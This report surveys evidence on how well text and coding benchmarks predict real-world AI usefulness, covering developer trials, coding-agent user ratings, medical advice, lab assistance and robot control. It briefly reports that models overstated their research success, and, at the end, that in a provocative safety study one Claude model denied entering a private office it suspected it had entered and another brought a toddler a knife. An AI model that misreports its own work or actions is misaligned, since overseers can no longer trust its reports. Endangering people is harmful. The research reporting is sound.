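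Both models also described their research as more successful than it was. Fable 5 was much better than other models at freelance projects but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol here, although one invention is too little evidence to rank them. The failure seems mainly due to the models, since they had a clear goal and money for experiments.

Evidence from inside Anthropic looks very different. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. In November 2026, after examining internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR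 found most informative.

These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's result. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review much of the code, and the share of code a model writes does not measure how much the model contributed to the ideas. If a researcher spends one day choosing an experiment and nine days programming and running it, a model that cuts the nine days to three shortens the project from ten days to four, even if it contributes no ideas. High scores on coding tests were therefore a reasonable sign that models would speed up research, but they did not show that a model could replace the researcher.

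### Developers with and without AI

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by randomizing access to it. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

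The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Coding scores would also have wrongly suggested a speed-up. Much of the slowdown probably came from the setting. The developers already knew their projects, the model lacked much of that background, and the developers had to spend time reviewing and correcting its suggestions. The result does not show that AI also slowed beginners or people starting new projects.

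Newer models seem to have reversed the effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that they speed developers up materially, but that the follow-up trial could not reliably measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to do that work without it.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer leaves out the five tasks where AI helps, the trial will show no saving.

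Developers had also begun running several agents at once. Two tasks that would take two hours each by hand might take three hours each when agents work on both at the same time. Each task then seems to take 50% longer, but the developer finishes both in three hours instead of four. The original trial compared hours per task, which is no longer a good measure of how much work a person gets done.

### User ratings and benchmark gains

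Speed is only one way to judge help, and a developer might prefer a slower agent that follows instructions. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) compared models using ratings from people doing their own work with OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users. Each time the agent stopped, users could rate it from one to five stars.

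The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the agent. In one comparison, users were 5.86% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as its better benchmark scores would suggest. In another, they were 7.83% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven related benchmarks. Users preferred Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. For writing a program from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than Sonnet 4 on the benchmark, but users rated it 17.9% lower.

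Only about 5% of sessions had a rating, so the researchers trained a program to estimate the missing ones from features such as the user's tone and whether the agent had saved its code. They then estimated average satisfaction as

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. For example, suppose the average rating is 4.1, and the program predicts an average of 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls to 4.0. This correction works even if the program is inaccurate, provided that rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike. They were alike in most respects, but people who gave ratings sent noticeably more messages.

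It is harder to say how closely user preferences followed benchmark gains. For GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, the paper reports a correlation of −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of figures it prints give about +0.3. Leaving out one type of task, repairing automated checks, changes that to about −0.35. Seven pairs are too few to show that users prefer agents with worse benchmark scores, and some of the averages come from as few as 35 ratings.

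The overall preference for Sonnet 4 is better evidence. Users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5, and code reached the shared project 16% less often, which suggests that some people gave up. Benchmarks usually supply a complete description of the task and then leave the agent alone, while real users explain themselves badly, change their minds and ask for revisions. The gap between the two 2025 models could come partly from how GPT-5 worked with people and partly from how OpenHands used it. The benchmarks tested agents, not written answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about text scores, though text tests leave out even more of the exchange between user and agent.

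### Medical advice that does not reach the patient

The medical trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested the model alone and with a user. Lead author Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

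The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method, which was often a search engine. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than those using their usual method.

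A text test would have measured the models' knowledge fairly well but predicted poorly how users would fare. In the study, neither exam-style medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures that occurred with real users. Real users often left out important symptoms. The model mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but users did not always recognise which suggestion mattered.

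The shortfall therefore came largely from the conversation between model and person. The users were only partly at fault, because a good doctor knows that patients leave things out and asks about them. A model that asked more questions and gave one clear recommendation might have helped more. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may be out of date. They still show that a result of 95% on written cases can fall to about a third when someone else has to supply the facts and use the answer.

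### Beginners in a laboratory

Laboratory work adds another difficulty, because a person can understand the instructions and still carry them out badly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet and leading language models from mid-2025, and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of standard laboratory tasks over eight weeks.

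In the group with models, 5.2% of people completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could not show whether models helped or hindered completion. The group with models had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but the large benefit some people had expected is less likely.

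Models had by then outscored experts on written tests of practical laboratory knowledge, so one might have expected a beginner with a model to do much of what an expert can. It is unclear from the trial how much of the shortfall came from poor advice and how much from poor use of it, but some probably came from the person and the setting. Beginners have to notice that a sample looks wrong before they can ask about it, and they need practice to handle it properly. People with newer models, or more training in questioning them, might do better.

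## Acting through a robot body

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people see and move using highly developed mechanisms that they never notice.

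Moravec's explanation suggests why text might teach physical skills badly, though he was not writing about language models. People seldom write down what they do without noticing. A recipe lists cracking an egg as a step but omits how hard to grip it. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly noted that many tasks people do effortlessly require fine motor skills and were still too hard for robots. The slow growth of METR's time horizons for self-driving cars fits this pattern.

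### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun has put numbers on the idea that text contains too little of what physical skill requires. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about 20 megabytes per second reaching the brain through the optic nerves. The total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun estimated that the training text of a large language model contains about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By that estimate, the child has received more than 50 times as much data. He concluded that most human knowledge of the physical world comes from seeing and handling things, not from language.

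The exact ratio means little, because in later talks LeCun assumed about 2 megabytes per second, which cuts the child's total to a tenth. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while writing is condensed. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful because a system can learn by predicting one part of what it sees from another. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how systems learn rather than on the number of bytes.

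His conclusion that text alone is not enough holds up better than the calculation. But robots can learn physical skills from much less experience than a child has. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Instead, a model learns from recordings of an operator guiding the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control.

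### Two routes from text to movement

One way to connect a language model to a robot is to have it write commands or code that a separate controller carries out. The controller turns an instruction such as "walk forward" into movements of the joints. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, cites an early example, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn and colleagues, 2022). That system gives each of the robot's skills the score

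chance that the skill helps with the instruction × chance that it works from here

The language model scores each possible action, and the robot's own training supplies the chance that the action will work. Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "look for a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in reach, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Text contributed knowledge of how people clean up spills but did not teach the robot how to move.

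A robot's body controller can produce impressive movement without any language model. *Inside the Robot Mind* explains that the kung fu routines of Unitree's humanoid robots come from a body controller trained on recordings of human experts, so the routines are little evidence of reasoning.

The other way is to train a model further on recordings of robots until it outputs movements itself. Developers call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google's RT-2, from 2023, represented each movement as a short string of tokens, so it could control a robot arm by predicting the next token. A version with 5 billion parameters, trained only on robot data, succeeded in 9% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A version of the same size, trained on text and images from the web before the robot data, succeeded in 42%. This is strong evidence that general training helps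 a robot deal with unfamiliar situations, though it does not separate the effect of the text from that of the images.

Later VLAs can also reason in words before they move. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a robot asked to sort laundry by colour. The robot first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and the rest in the black one, then plans to pick up a red sweater.

Researchers can combine the two routes by having a general model supervise a VLA. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Claude plays robotics*, using a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. General models that directed the hand themselves completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. Every model did far better when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement and the model could accept, change or replace it.

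But MolmoAct did even better with no supervisor. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at directing the hand itself, was a worse supervisor than two older Claude models because it overrode too many of MolmoAct's good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, some general models sometimes succeeded, Mythos Preview most often. A general model therefore seems to help most in unfamiliar situations, as web training did for RT-2.

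### Driving a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test of general models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included adding a number on an abacus, playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. Each model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, for 100 scored episodes per model.

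| Model | Episodes completed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The other models scored lower. Astra's lead is probably real, but the gap between Fable 5.2 and Sol is too small to show which is better. Because all ten episodes of a task start from the same notes, one lucky or unlucky practice session can affect all of them.

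Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes. This partly matches Moravec's observation, since adding numbers went better than household chores. But moving a bead on an abacus also requires precise finger movement. Beads and piano keys stay in place and keep their shape, which may matter more than how much thinking a task requires.

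*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, compares robot skill with other abilities across more models. Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. Among 21 language models, this rating had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on 13 coding benchmarks, the same as PACE's average for forecasting agent scores. Coding scores therefore put the models in roughly the same order as the robot rating did.

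Coding scores did not predict how good the newest models would be in the humanoid test. GPT-6.2 Astra's Playground rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, based on older models. A lead of d points on Playground's scale multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by 10^(d/400), so Astra's odds are about nine times higher than expected. Fable 5.2 is 190 points above its own forecast. Coding scores alone would have put Fable 5.2 slightly ahead of Astra, but Astra leads by about 130 points.

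Improvement in coding predicted improvement with robots even less well. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84 and the robot rating rose by 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the rating rose by 317 points. Playground suspects that some developers now train their models specifically for robots, though its data cannot confirm this.

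A broader measure of ability doesn't explain the difference either. GPT-6 Astra scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), yet it led Playground's robot ratings after its release in September. After Playground adjusted for both the Intelligence Index and coding, GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the trend. These comparisons don't fully separate text from action, because many coding benchmarks test agents, and so does part of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). A test of text alone would probably not predict robot skill any better.

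Results on physical robots are lower but also rising. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. On the hardest tasks of another benchmark with real robots, Playground found that the best language model fully completed one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. In Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on jobs such as making milk tea, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero on robot manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

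### Picking brackets on a car line

A robot with its own specialised model did much better at one factory job. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA, in November 2026. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. It had a 96% success rate, with one Gemini model keeping track of the job and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands.

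This figure is not comparable with Astra's 61 episodes. Astra had five practice runs at each of ten different tasks in simulation. The factory robot did one narrow task, using a model trained on robot data and then trained further for the job. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robot's maker, Apptronik, said a few weeks of this extra training had improved performance significantly, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. The trial is therefore good evidence that robots can work outside the laboratory, but weak evidence that a model which writes well can control one.

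Google has not disclosed the number of trials or whether the robot kept pace with the line. The definition of success also matters. If the 96% refers to single brackets and a car needs 20, the robot would complete only 44% of the sets (0.96²⁰) without a mistake.

Performance varies greatly even between similar movements. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Written instructions for the two tasks would be almost the same, but screwing a bulb in also requires lining up the thread. The newer model also improved unevenly. Its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid but only from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

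### Fetching a beach ball

A language model can also help people program a robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The teams each had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with a handheld controller and then with their own software.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished with their own software, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the instructions online were plentiful but partly wrong. The team without Claude dismissed the easiest method after reading a false claim, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. That team was faster at some later steps, such as writing the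 program to steer the robot. The experiment had only two teams, whose members all used Claude daily, so it cannot show how much a model would help other people.

In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, repeat the software tasks three times without a team. It averaged under ten minutes for four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361.

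Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. The employees had fetched the ball with the handheld controller by watching it and correcting each push, but neither team could write a program to do this. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one, so the robot was capable of the task. Unlike connecting to a sensor, which depends on written documentation, nudging a ball depends on feedback that arrives only after each push.

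### Seeing, controlling and planning

A robot that misses a cup may have misjudged where the cup is, moved its hand badly or planned to do the wrong thing. Berman and colleagues separated these causes by changing what a model could see or control. They let models move a cursor over the image from the gripper's camera to learn which object was under it and how far away that object was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% with no change to the arm or its controls, so many of its earlier failures had come from perception. Every model they tested also steered a simulated robot dog better when given a compass reading.

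While controlling a real robot dog, Opus 4.6 saw a small trash can slightly left of a mark in the centre of its view and decided the way was clear. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres. The model had recognised the object correctly but misjudged its position.

Newer models do better with images than with written descriptions. Older Claude models improved when the researchers replaced images with text, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. GPT-6 Astra also did better with images in a small experiment by the data company Toloka. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 90% of attempts at selecting objects when it used camera images to guide a real robot's arms. It succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version when it used text descriptions to choose ready-made motions.

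Control is a separate problem. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 corrections a second, but the models Berman and colleagues tested could act only once every few seconds. The researchers paused the simulation between actions so that this delay would not matter, and also let the models write programs that would run at full speed. Even so, no model got a collapsed humanoid back on its feet. This result dates from July 2026, before the models in the separate humanoid test came out.

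Some clumsy movements seem to be another case of a model failing to act on what it knows. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The model could therefore make the movement, and it would almost certainly have mentioned the handles if asked how to lift a pot.

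To test planning without perception, Berman and colleagues took away the camera, showed models a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked for every command in advance. Models generally struggled at first and improved with a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. They had learned one sequence of moves rather than how to plan a route. Memory also matters. In the test that 新智元 describes, GPT-6 Astra fitted blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In both failures it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

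These weaknesses can make a model that behaves well in writing dangerous in a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Such misunderstandings cannot explain all of the bad behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates would not apply to ordinary use.
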